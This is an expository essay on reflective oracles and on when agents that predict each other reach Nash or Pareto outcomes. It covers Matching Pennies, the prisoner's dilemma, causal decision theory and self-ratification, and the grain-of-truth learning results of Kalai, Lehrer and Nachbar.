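# Reflective and cooperative oracles: when agents that predict each other reach Nash or Pareto outcomes

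## Two agents that predict each other: the problem and the reflective oracle

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that correctly predicts what computer programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) proposed it in *Reflective Oracles* as a missing foundation for game theory. A player with this device can treat its opponents as ordinary parts of the world and still know how they will behave.

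The reflective oracle bears on an older question about whether two agents who understand each other completely, but cannot communicate, will cooperate. If each agent takes the best action given the oracle's prediction of the other, they can reach an outcome that both dislike. Some researchers accept this as the result of rational prediction. Others would give the agents a different rule, choose an oracle that gives the players good outcomes (a "cooperative oracle"), or have each agent treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. These positions share some mathematics, which is easiest to introduce through a game with coins.

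### Matching Pennies between two programs

In Matching Pennies two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices agree, the first player wins a dollar. If they differ, the second player wins it. Suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each has the other's source code. (It sounds circular for two programs to contain each other's code, but Kleene's second recursion theorem, the result behind programs that print their own text, shows how to write them.)

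A deterministic program makes one definite move in a given situation, so there are only four cases to check. If both programs play heads, the second loses, and it would have played tails if it had predicted heads. If the first plays heads and the second plays tails, the first loses, and it would have switched if it had predicted correctly. The other two cases work the same way. Every pair of moves has a loser that would have moved differently given a correct prediction, so the two programs cannot both act on correct predictions, however intelligent they are.

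If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, the first runs a copy of the second, which runs a copy of the first, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses a move. The economist Ken Binmore described the difficulty in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He accepted that a universal machine can work out what any opposing machine will do, but argued that it can't do so flawlessly while it is also one of the players. In this sense, he called perfect rationality an unattainable ideal.

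Giving both players more computing power does not by itself let them predict each other. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that decides, for any ordinary program, whether the program ever stops, which no ordinary program can decide in general. A player with a halting oracle could predict any ordinary opponent, but not every opponent who also has one, because the oracle covers only programs that don't use it. A stronger device could cover programs with halting oracles, but the same problem returns when both players have the stronger device. No device can give definite, correct answers about all programs that use that same device, because someone could write a program that looks up its own predicted output and returns the opposite. Logicians call this kind of argument diagonalisation.

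Game theory's standard solution to Matching Pennies is for both players to randomise, each showing heads half the time. Each player then wins half the time whichever side they show, so neither can gain by changing strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues accept this solution but object that the classical theory needs an explicit list of players at the outset and gives them a special status, although a real player is a physical object like a rock or a cloud. They wanted to derive the randomness, and game theory with it, from an account of how one program predicts another.

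### One prisoner's dilemma

Matching Pennies has a loser in every round. Mutual prediction becomes more interesting when both players could do well, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players cooperates or defects. Let p be the probability that the first player cooperates and q the probability that the second does. The online essay *Cooperative Oracles Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* uses these payoffs:

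U1 = 2q − p

U2 = 2p − q

Cooperating costs a player 1 and hands the other player 2. When nobody randomises, four outcomes are possible.

| First player | Second player | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| cooperates | defects | −1 | 2 |
| defects | cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| defects | defects | 0 | 0 |

The first player cannot control q, and any increase in p leaves it worse off. Its best choice is therefore p = 0 whatever q is, and by the same reasoning the second player's best choice is q = 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game.

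Mutual defection is also worse for both players than mutual cooperation, which would give each of them 1 instead of 0. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, so mutual defection does not qualify. More generally, if p and q are both below 1, raising both by the same small amount ε raises both payoffs by ε, so the outcome is not Pareto optimal. If at least one player cooperates with certainty, every change that helps one player hurts the other. The Pareto optimal outcomes are therefore those with p = 1 or q = 1. These include mutual cooperation, but also the unfair outcome in which one player cooperates for sure, the other defects for sure, and the payoffs are −1 and 2.

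Now suppose the two players are in separate rooms, each has the other's source code, and they play only once. They cannot signal to each other, or reward or punish each other afterwards. If both still cooperate because of what each has worked out about the other, this is acausal cooperation, which is cooperation between agents who can model each other but cannot affect or signal to each other. The obstacle in the payoff formulas is that nothing the first player does affects q. But q may well depend on what the second player predicts about the first, so it matters a lot where predictions come from and what makes them correct.

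### The definition of a reflective oracle

An oracle machine, as Fallenstein and colleagues define it, is an ordinary program that can also flip a coin with any rational bias and query an external device, the oracle. A query is a pair (M, r), where M is an oracle machine that is sure to finish and output 0 or 1, and r is a rational number between 0 and 1. The question is whether M outputs 1 with probability above r. The oracle returns 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it may choose between them at random. Separate calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query, so the probabilities P(O(M, r) = 1) for all queries describe the oracle O completely.

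An oracle O is reflective if two conditions hold for every query:

- if P(M outputs 1) > r, then O(M, r) = 1 with certainty;
- if P(M outputs 1) < r, then O(M, r) = 0 with certainty.

The machine M in these conditions has access to O itself, so the oracle's answers help determine the behaviour they describe. When M outputs 1 with probability exactly r, neither condition applies, and the oracle may return 1 with any probability.

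A single query returns only a yes or no, but a program can estimate a probability by asking repeatedly with different thresholds. Let output 1 stand for cooperation, and suppose the opponent cooperates with probability 0.3. A query with threshold 1/2 returns 0. Threshold 1/4 then returns 1, threshold 3/8 returns 0, and threshold 5/16 returns 0. After four queries the player knows that the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.3125, and each further query halves that range. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the search converges on the right value even if a threshold equals the exact probability and the answer there is random. The search doesn't require running the opponent, so it avoids an infinite loop.

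Programs that might run forever need a slightly different second condition. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, require the answer 0 whenever P(M outputs 0) > 1 − r. For a program that always finishes, this is equivalent to the old condition. For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle must return 1 at thresholds below 0.3 and 0 at thresholds above 0.5, but its answers in between are unconstrained. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, also requires the answers to switch from 1 to 0 at a single value in that range, as if that value were the program's probability of outputting 1.

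### The liar machine

The program that does the opposite of its own prediction is still there to be written. Call it L. It queries the oracle on (L, 1/2), whether it is itself more likely than not to output 1, and then outputs the opposite of the answer:

L = 1 − O(L, 1/2)

Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1 to this query, so that L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were greater than 1/2, L would output 1 less than half the time, and a reflective oracle would have to return 0 with certainty. Then x would be 0, a contradiction. If x were less than 1/2, L would output 1 more than half the time, and the oracle would have to return 1 with certainty. Then x would be 1, again a contradiction. So x must be 1/2. L then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the threshold, so a fifty-fifty answer breaks neither condition. Leike and colleagues point out that every reflective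 oracle must answer this query this way.

The oracle's answer about L is random only when the query's threshold is exactly 0.5. A query with threshold 0.49 returns 1 with certainty, and one with threshold 0.51 returns 0 with certainty. Queries at other thresholds can therefore reveal that L outputs 1 with probability 0.5, which is all there is to know about what L will do. The same holds for liars built with other thresholds. For example, a liar with threshold 0.9 gets the answer 1 with probability 0.1, so it outputs 1 with probability 0.9, which equals its threshold.

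Matching Pennies splits the liar's two roles between two programs. Output 1 means heads. The first player, A, wants to match, so it plays O(B, 1/2), which is heads if B plays heads with probability above 1/2. The second player, B, wants to differ, so it plays 1 − O(A, 1/2). If A played heads with probability above 1/2, B would always play tails, and then A would always play tails too, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so A must play heads exactly half the time. B must as well, since any other probability would make A's play certain. The oracle's random answers at the threshold therefore produce the mixed strategies of classical game theory, even though neither program flips a coin itself.

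### Why a reflective oracle exists

The liar is a single program, but a reflective oracle has to be right about all programs at once, and any of them may consult it about any other. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle exists. They did this by showing that a fixed point exists, which here is a complete set of predictions that comes true when every program acts on it.

An infinite table can list the behaviour of an oracle and of every machine. For each query (M, r), the entry query(M, r) gives the probability that the oracle returns 1. For each machine M, the entry eval(M) gives the probability that M outputs 1. For now, the entries can be any numbers between 0 and 1. In most such tables, the oracle's listed answers are wrong about the machines' listed behaviour, and that behaviour does not follow from the machines' code.

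The proof then sets up a rule f for correcting tables. Given an old table, f yields the set of all new tables whose entries satisfy certain conditions. The new query(M, r) must be 1 if the old eval(M) is greater than r and 0 if it is less than r, and it can be anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. The new eval(M) comes from running M for exactly one step. This works because the proof counts a half-finished computation, with everything written on its tape, as a machine in its own right, so that it has its own entry in the old table. What happens next depends on the step:

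- An ordinary step turns M into some machine N. The new eval(M) is the old eval(N).
- A coin flip turns M into N with probability c and into N′ otherwise. The new eval(M) is c·eval(N) + (1 − c)·eval(N′).
- A query to the oracle turns M into N if the answer is 1 and into N′ if it is 0. With x as the old table's probability of the answer 1, the new eval(M) is x·eval(N) + (1 − x)·eval(N′).
- If M halts, the new eval(M) is its output, 1 or 0. (Any other output leaves the entry free.)

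A fixed point of f is a table that belongs to its own set of corrections. Every eval entry in such a table agrees with what the code does over one step. By induction on the number of steps, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most the probability that M does not output 0. If M is sure to finish with 0 or 1, these bounds are equal, so eval(M) is the probability that M outputs 1. The condition on the query entries is then the definition of a reflective oracle. If M loops forever, the step conditions require only that eval(M) equal itself, which is true of any number. This is why an oracle has freedom over unfinished computations.

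It remains to show that f has a fixed point. Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 that a rule assigning to each point of a space a set of points in that space has a fixed point if three conditions hold. The space must be non-empty, convex (it contains every mixture of any two of its points) and compact (roughly, it is bounded and includes its own edges). Each assigned set must be non-empty and convex. The rule must have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of points converges, and a sequence of permitted responses to those points also converges, then the limit of the responses is a permitted response to the limit of the points. Game theorists call such a rule a Kakutani map. Kakutani's theorem covers only finitely many dimensions, but the table has infinitely many entries, so the proof uses Ky Fan's 1952 extension of the theorem.

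Most of the conditions are easy to check. The set of tables is convex because the average of two tables is a table, and it is compact because it is an infinite product of intervals from 0 to 1. Each entry in a corrected table has either one permitted value or the whole interval, so the set of corrections is non-empty and convex. The closed graph condition takes more care. It requires that when a sequence of tables converges and their corrections converge too, the limit of the corrections is a permitted correction of the limit table. This can be checked one query at a time. If eval(M) is above r in the limit, it is above r from some point in the sequence onwards, so the corrections are 1 from that point and their limit is 1. By the same argument, if eval(M) is below r in the limit, the corrections converge to 0. If eval(M) equals r in the limit, any value from 0 to 1 is permitted, so the condition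 holds whatever the corrections converge to.

The oracle's freedom to randomise matters in this last case. Suppose the definition instead required the answer 0 whenever the probability equals r. For a sequence of machines whose probabilities fall towards r from above, the correct answer would be 1 for every machine but 0 at the limit, so the graph would not be closed. If the oracle could return either answer at equality but could not randomise, the permitted set would contain only the numbers 0 and 1, and so would not be convex. The liar, L, shows why these failures matter. Its corrected answer is 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above 1/2, so a graph of the correction is a step down. The diagonal, on which answer and correction agree, crosses the step halfway along its vertical edge, so without that edge there would be no consistent answer.

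Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point, but Leike and colleagues found an algorithm that computes one in the limit. It works with finite pieces of an oracle. A piece of size k covers only the first k queries and rounds every probability to a multiple of 2 to the power −k. A computer can check a piece in finite time by running the machines for k steps and testing whether the results so far contradict the answers. Any true reflective oracle, suitably rounded, passes this test at every size, so a search through larger and larger pieces, each refining the last, converges to a reflective oracle. Such an oracle is called limit computable, which means that one can stop the program at any time and read off a provisional answer, and the answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form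 (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result from outputs of 0 and 1 to any finite set of outputs.

A reflective oracle cannot replace a halting oracle, because the liar would then produce a contradiction again. Leike and colleagues suppose that some machine could decide halting with the help of any reflective oracle, and they apply it to the limit computable one. A program could then calculate, to within a third, the probability that the oracle returns 1 to a query about that same program, and do the opposite without using randomness. Because the program uses no randomness, the oracle must answer a definite 0 or 1. The calculation is precise enough to tell which, so the program always contradicts the oracle's answer. The original liar causes no contradiction because it can only sample the oracle's answer, not calculate its probability.

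### Many oracles, all of them accurate

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there are generally many. For example, the program T = O(T, 1/2) reverses the liar by outputting whatever the oracle answers about it. If the oracle returns 1 with certainty, T outputs 1 with certainty, so the answer is correct. Returning 0 with certainty is also correct, and so is returning 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each prediction is correct once the oracle has made it, and nothing in T's code favours one over another.

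The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, with more at stake. A matching agent cooperates with the probability it predicts that the other will cooperate. An oracle machine can do this with two queries on average. It finds the other player's probability one binary digit at a time, by the halving search described above, and flips a fair coin after each digit. It stops the first time the coin (read as 0 or 1) differs from the digit, and cooperates if that digit was 1. Its chance of cooperating is then exactly the probability the digits represent.

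When two matching agents play each other, the first agent's rule makes p equal to q, and the second agent's rule makes q equal to p. These are the same equation, and every common value solves it, so the oracle's answers are correct whichever common value they give. If they put both players' probability of cooperating at 0, both defect. If they put it at 1, both cooperate, and if they put it at 0.37, each cooperates 37 per cent of the time.

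Each of these values belongs to a full reflective oracle, correct about all other programs as well. The second part of Fallenstein and colleagues' existence theorem lets us fix the oracle's answers to some queries in advance and still find answers to the rest that satisfy the two conditions. For any t between 0 and 1, we can fix the answers about the two agents at 1 for thresholds below t and 0 for thresholds above t. The agents consult the oracle only about each other, so they cooperate with probability t. The fixed answers are therefore correct, and the theorem guarantees that suitable answers to all other queries exist.

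When p and q both equal t, each player's payoff is 2t − t = t. Two matching agents can therefore get any payoff from 0 (mutual defection) to 1 (mutual cooperation) with an oracle that predicts both of them accurately. The agents' code and the requirement that the oracle be accurate don't determine which payoff they get, so anyone who wants mutual cooperation has to select among the accurate oracles. Agents that choose their best response to the prediction always get 0 in this game, because Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and the dilemma's only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

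## The case that mutual prediction leads to Nash equilibria, and so to defection

Fallenstein and colleagues begin with one agent in a world, give it a standard decision rule, and then add more agents of the same kind. They prove that these agents play Nash equilibria, rather than assuming it. Because the argument uses no separate theory of games, anyone who wants two such agents to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has to dispute the decision rule for a single agent.

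The idea that games need no separate theory of rationality is older than reflective oracles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that rationality means the same thing whether or not other agents are involved. He saw other people's acts, like accidents and storms, as "just facts about an uncertain world", and thought their preferences matter only because they help to predict those acts. This view leaves open how an agent could have correct beliefs about an opponent who is also predicting it, which the oracle makes possible.

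### An agent that makes one query

Fallenstein and colleagues represent the world with a world program, W, an oracle machine that simulates everything, including the agent, and returns a description of what happened. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, W first draws a hypothesis at random according to the agent's probabilities and then runs it.

The agent, A, outputs 0 or 1. To choose, it needs to know what each output would lead to, so the construction includes a second program, W(a), which gives the outcome when the agent's output is replaced with a. If the agent is a robot in a simulated physical world, W(1) runs the same world with the robot's output signal set to 1. When a is the action the agent really takes, W(a) must equal the actual outcome, W(), so W() = W(A()).

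Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. Let v(a) be the expected utility of W(a). Under this theory, the agent outputs 1 if v(1) is larger and 0 if v(0) is larger. If they are equal, it may output either or choose at random. We can assume utilities lie between 0 and 1 because rescaling them doesn't change any preference.

The agent can't estimate v(1) and v(0) by running the world many times, since the world may contain another agent that is running the world to predict the first. Instead, Fallenstein and colleagues define a comparison machine, E. It runs W(1) and W(0) once each, looks up the utilities u(1) and u(0) of the two outcomes, and outputs 1 with probability

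(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

The difference in utility lies between −1 and 1, so this is always a valid probability. The agent then consists of a single query:

A = O(E, 1/2)

The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 more than half the time and takes the answer as its action. It never runs E itself, and a single query always finishes, so any world can contain such agents without a risk of endless simulation.

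Suppose the agent gets $20 for outputting 0 and $15 for outputting 1, and its utility is the dollar amount divided by 20. Then u(0) = 1 and u(1) = 0.75, and E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle must return 0, and the agent gets the $20.

The general proof, their Theorem 3.1, takes little more than this. The probability that E outputs 1, averaged over everything random in the world, is (v(1) − v(0) + 1)/2. If v(1) is larger than v(0), this is above 1/2 and a reflective oracle must return 1. If v(1) is smaller, it is below 1/2 and the oracle must return 0. If they are equal, it is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may return either. An agent following causal decision theory would choose the same way. So the oracle meets the reflective conditions for the query (E, 1/2) if and only if the agent maximises expected utility. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then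 the better of those with the third, and so on.

### From one agent to several

Nothing in this construction prevents W from containing other agents. With n agents, Fallenstein and colleagues write the world as F(A1(), ..., An()), where F turns everyone's actions into an outcome. Agent i considers action a by putting a in its own place and leaving the other agents where they are:

Wi(a) = F(A1(), ..., a, ..., An())

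Each agent has its own utility function and its own comparison machine, Ei, and plays O(Ei, 1/2). Let si be the probability that agent i outputs 1. Theorem 4.1 concerns the ordinary game in which each player's payoff is its expected utility given everyone's actions. The probabilities s1 to sn form a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if the oracle meets the reflective conditions for all n queries about the comparison machines.

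A set of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best for it, given the others' strategies. With those strategies fixed, player i's expected utility from action a is the expected utility of Wi(a). By the single-agent theorem, player i chooses only actions that maximise this quantity if and only if the oracle is reflective about Ei. The players' strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective about Ei for every player i. Separate oracle calls must also be independent, because players randomise separately in a Nash equilibrium.

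The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section has payoffs between −1 and 2, so (U + 1)/3 puts them on the scale from 0 to 1. Let output 1 mean cooperation, and let q be the probability that the second player cooperates. The first player's expected utilities are then:

v(1) = 2q/3

v(0) = (2q + 1)/3

Cooperating lowers the first player's expected payoff by 1/3, whatever q is. E1 therefore outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3, and a reflective oracle must return 0 with certainty. The same calculation holds for the second player, so both defect. There are many reflective oracles, but they all give this answer.

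Accurate prediction isn't needed for this result. E1 has probability 1/3 for every value of q, so an agent that was badly wrong about its opponent would defect too. Adding the oracle shows that even perfect mutual prediction would not change the outcome.

Prediction matters more in Matching Pennies. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let output 1 mean heads. The first player wants the coins to match. If the second player shows heads with probability q, the first player expects a payoff of q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so by the formula E1 outputs 1 with probability q. The second player wants the coins to differ, so E2 outputs 1 with probability 1 − p, where p is the first player's probability of heads.

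The players therefore behave like the two Matching Pennies programs in the previous section, so p and q must both be 1/2. Both comparison machines are exactly at the threshold, so the oracle again supplies the randomness.

Mixed strategies are puzzling in the classical theory. Against an opponent who shows heads half the time, heads, tails and every mixture of them do equally well, so a player has no reason of its own to choose fifty-fifty. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, found it strange that the theory should still demand one particular mixture. When an agent is built around an oracle, the oracle sets the mixture rather than the agent. The agent's query is exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may give either answer with any probability, but any probability other than one half would move the other player's query off its threshold and make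 the predictions inconsistent.

### Every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle

Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. Let the oracle return 1 to the query about Ei with player i's equilibrium probability. By the multi-agent theorem, these answers are reflective. The second part of the existence theorem, which the previous section used for matching agents, then guarantees that all other queries can be answered reflectively without changing these answers.

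This can leave best responders with a bad outcome even when a better equilibrium is available. In HiLo, two players each choose high or low. Each gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and 0 if they differ. There are three Nash equilibria: both choose high, both choose low, or each chooses high with probability 1/3. For each equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that produces it, even the third, in which each player gets only 2/3 on average. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* describes the oracle as selecting a fixed point that is common knowledge among the players. For best responders, every fixed point is a Nash equilibrium, and the only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

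Fallenstein and colleagues also derive reflective oracle answers from the Nash equilibria of games. Their Theorem 5.1 covers any finite set of n queries whose machines consult the oracle only about queries in the same set and make at most B calls each, for some fixed B. For each such set, they construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria supply reflective answers to the queries.

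In this game, each query has its own main player, whose probability of playing 1 is the oracle's probability of returning 1 on that query. The player's expected payoff is the probability that the query's machine outputs 1 if it plays 1, and the query's threshold if it plays 0. Its best response is therefore to play 1 when the machine's probability of outputting 1 is above the threshold and 0 when it is below, as the definition of a reflective oracle requires.

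The other 2nB players are there because a machine may make the same query several times and get independent answers, while a player makes only one move. Each main player has B copies to supply these answers, and each copy has an auxiliary player. The copy gets a payoff of 1 if its move matches the auxiliary's. The auxiliary gets a payoff of 1 if its move matches the main player's and the copy's move does not.

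Under these payoffs, each copy must play 1 with the same probability as its main player. Suppose the main player plays 1 with probability x and the copy does so with probability y. The auxiliary's expected payoff is (1 − x)y from playing 0 and x(1 − y) from playing 1. If x is strictly between 0 and 1, the auxiliary can't always play the same move, because the copy would match it and the auxiliary would then gain by switching. It must therefore randomise, which requires the two payoffs to be equal, so y = x. If x is 0 or 1, a similar argument shows that y must equal x.

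The liar, L, is the smallest interesting case. It makes one query, about itself, so n = 1, B = 1 and the game has three players. L outputs 1 when the oracle returns 0, so the main player gets 1 for playing 1 if the copy plays 0, and nothing if the copy plays 1. Playing 0 always gives it 1/2. The copy plays 1 with probability x, so the two options are equally good when 1 − x = 1/2, which gives x = 1/2, the same answer as before. Any method for finding Nash equilibria also finds reflective answers for a set of this kind, whereas the general existence proof doesn't provide a way to find them.

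Accurate prediction leads agents to a Nash equilibrium of the game they are in only if they also choose best responses. The equilibrium in this construction belongs to a different game, in which the main players are the oracle's answers and their payoffs reward accuracy. Suppose two programs each cooperate if the oracle returns 1 when asked whether the other is more likely than not to cooperate. Their two queries lead to a game with six players, and the answers that make both programs cooperate are part of an equilibrium of that game, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

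### What stays fixed when one action changes

The case for defection depends on how an agent evaluates the action it doesn't take. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first player uses the same q to evaluate cooperating and defecting, because the definition of Wi(a) replaces one agent's action and leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged. When the player compares the two actions, q cancels out and only what the player loses by cooperating remains.

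The requirement that W() = W(A()) constrains W(a) only for the action the agent takes, so it allows definitions other than this one. Suppose both players run the same program, and each evaluates its actions as if the other would make the same move, so that W(a) = F(a, a). On the rescaled payoffs, u(1) is 2/3 and u(0) is 1/3, so E outputs 1 with probability 2/3, the oracle must return 1, and both players cooperate. W(a) is then correct for the action taken, since both players do make the same move. The single-agent theorem still applies with this W(a) in place of the causal one, but the multi-agent theorem does not, because its proof requires the other agents' behaviour to stay fixed.

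Causal decision theorists hold the other agent's choice fixed because an agent's own choice doesn't cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who think alike and know it. If one twin cooperates, that is good evidence that the other does too. But the twins have no contact, so cooperating doesn't cause the other to cooperate, and each twin does better by defecting whatever the other does. The entry calls cooperation "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but doesn't help produce one.

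Gibbard makes the same distinction with two kinds of conditional. A player who expects to be predicted can reasonably think, "If I am going to do A, then he expects me to do A." But it doesn't follow that if the player were to do A, the opponent would have expected it. If the rational move is B, the opponent expects B and would be surprised if the player did A instead.

He illustrates the difference with a sum. Someone has won two prizes, worth $58 and $67, and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. The winner is slow at arithmetic but always right. Before working out the answer, the winner can truly say, "If I am going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130." That is no reason to mark $130, because the total is $125 whatever the winner marks. Similarly, a reflective oracle guarantees that if an agent is going to cooperate with certainty,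 the oracle predicts that it will cooperate. This gives a defecting agent no reason to think that the other player would have acted differently if the agent had cooperated.

Gibbard also uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who assumes that the opponent would foresee and accommodate any choice will drive straight on, and if both reason this way they crash. This is a good objection to treating a simultaneous game as if one player moved first, but not to two copies of a program that each assume the other will do the same, since both would swerve. The sum is a better argument against such copies, but the comparison is imperfect because the total doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, while the other copy's move comes from the same reasoning as one's own.

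### Actions that ratify themselves

A causal decision theorist can consider what an action reveals. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their result with self-ratification, a condition that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss in their work on causal decision theory. An action meets this condition if it still has the highest causal expected utility after the agent has updated its beliefs on taking that action. In Matching Pennies between good predictors, flipping the coin meets the condition for the first player, but playing heads does not. Playing heads is evidence that the second player has predicted heads and will show tails, in which case the first player would rather show tails.

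In the twins' prisoner's dilemma, only defection is ratifiable, even though each twin takes full account of the resemblance between them. A twin who learns that it is about to cooperate should expect the other to cooperate too, but it would then get 2 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. If it learns that it is about to defect, it should expect the other to defect, and defecting then gives it 0, while cooperating would give it −1.

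Fallenstein and colleagues claim only that reflectivity is similar to self-ratification. Ratification tests one agent's choice, while a reflective oracle constrains all the players' mixed strategies together. Ratification also doesn't always settle which option to choose. In HiLo between good predictors, both high and low are self-ratifying, and the encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory calls the choice between several self-ratifying options an open problem.

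Gibbard used ratification to argue against the philosopher Edward McClennen, who thought that playing against rational opponents required a different sort of rationality from dealing with nature. Gibbard imagined a gene that makes smoking cause cancer and also makes people who enjoy smoking reckless enough to smoke. Someone's decision to smoke is then evidence that smoking is dangerous for them, and a decision to refrain is evidence that it would have been safe.

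He then supposed that the probability of having the gene rises continuously with the chance of smoking that people give themselves. At some chance of smoking, the two options look equally good, which makes that mixture ratifiable. So the puzzle of mixed strategies arises even with only one player. It comes from actions that give evidence about things they can't affect, such as a gene or an opponent's prediction, and this supports the claim that players are ordinary parts of the world.

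### What Nash play requires the players to know

Epistemic game theory, which studies how players' beliefs affect their choices, gives a separate account of when Nash play occurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic game theory, two players reach a Nash equilibrium if each plays a best response to its beliefs about the other's strategy and those beliefs are correct. Neither has to know that the other is rational. Common knowledge of rationality, which means that both are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on, isn't enough to guarantee a Nash equilibrium. In HiLo, for example, if Ann is sure that Bob will choose low and Bob is sure that Ann will choose high, then Ann chooses low, Bob chooses high, and they both get nothing.

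Games with three or more players require stronger assumptions. A theorem that Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger published in 1995 assumes that the players share a common prior under which their choices are independent, that they have common knowledge of what each expects the others to do, and that each is certain the others are rational. Their expectations then form a Nash equilibrium. Without independence, the result is a correlated equilibrium, a broader concept that allows players to base their moves on related private signals.

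Critics of Nash equilibrium ask how players who choose simultaneously could have correct beliefs about each other's choices. Some defenders appeal to a shared history or culture. The reflective oracle provides correct beliefs more directly, since every player consults the same accurate oracle and separate calls are independent. But this setup is stipulated for idealised agents. It shows that players can predict each other without contradiction, but doesn't explain how they would come to do so. The 2015 theorem also covers only single-round games, so it doesn't apply to agents who have to learn from experience whom they face.

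## The same case for agents that must learn whom they face

Players who meet repeatedly can start without knowing each other's strategies and learn from what they see. Suppose they play the same game for infinitely many rounds, and each wants to maximise the sum of its payoffs, with a payoff t rounds ahead multiplied by δ^t. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and higher values mean more patience. A strategy now specifies what to do after every possible history of play.

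Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied Bayesian players in this setting. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies its opponents might be using. It updates the prior by Bayes's rule and plays a best response to its beliefs. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the opponents are actually using. If every player's prior meets this condition, the players learn to predict the course of play accurately, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

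### Learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In an equilibrium of the repeated game, players need not play a single-round equilibrium in each round. A grim trigger player cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. With the payoffs used here, two such players each get 1 per round, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − δ). A player who defects against grim trigger gets 2 in that round and at most 0 in every later one. Cooperation is therefore a best response if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium for any δ.

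The players' priors can determine which of these they reach. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each player thinks that the other either plays grim trigger or always defects. Let g be the probability it gives to constant defection. If it cooperates in the first round and responds sensibly afterwards, it gets 10 in total against grim trigger and −1 against constant defection. If it defects in the first round, it gets 2 or 0. Cooperating is better when

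10(1 − g) − g > 2(1 − g)

or g < 8/9. Two players who both start with g = 0.5 cooperate forever, and two who both start with g = 0.95 defect forever. All four players have a grain of truth in their priors, and all four learn to predict their opponents correctly.

This example works because the best response to any such prior is either grim trigger or constant defection. Leike and colleagues describe a larger set of strategies with the same property. Each strategy cooperates until a chosen round or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. Because any defection makes these strategies defect forever, a player facing them only has to choose when to defect first, and every choice gives a strategy in the set.

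The set loses this property if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. For example, a player who thinks its opponent probably always defects may do best to defect first. If the opponent cooperated, the player should then cooperate, in case the opponent is playing tit for tat and will cooperate again in return. No strategy in the enlarged set does this. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that same set.

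### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

The economist John Nachbar showed why the problem is hard in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996). He considers repeated Matching Pennies between players who each think that the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin every round. If the opponent does use one of these strategies, a player can easily learn which. But a best response uses what the player learns, by matching or avoiding the opponent's habitual move, so it can't be one of the three strategies, since none of them adapts.

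Suppose both players respond to the first move they see and then stick with their choice, which is optimal given their beliefs. If both open with heads, the first player, who wants to match, keeps playing heads, and the second switches to tails. The first player then loses every round. It has seen heads followed by tails, so it concludes that its opponent is tossing a coin. Every move is equally good against a coin, so the first player has no reason to change, and play never resembles the fifty-fifty equilibrium.

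Allowing more complicated strategies doesn't help by itself, because the best responses become more complicated too. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that no set of strategies can meet three conditions together in a large class of games:

- Learnability: if both players use strategies in the set, each learns to predict the other's play, at least in almost all rounds.
- Diversity: for every randomising strategy, the set contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability. For every deterministic strategy, the set also contains the opponent's versions of it with the actions relabelled.
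- Consistency: each player has a strategy in the set that is as close as we like to a best response to its beliefs.

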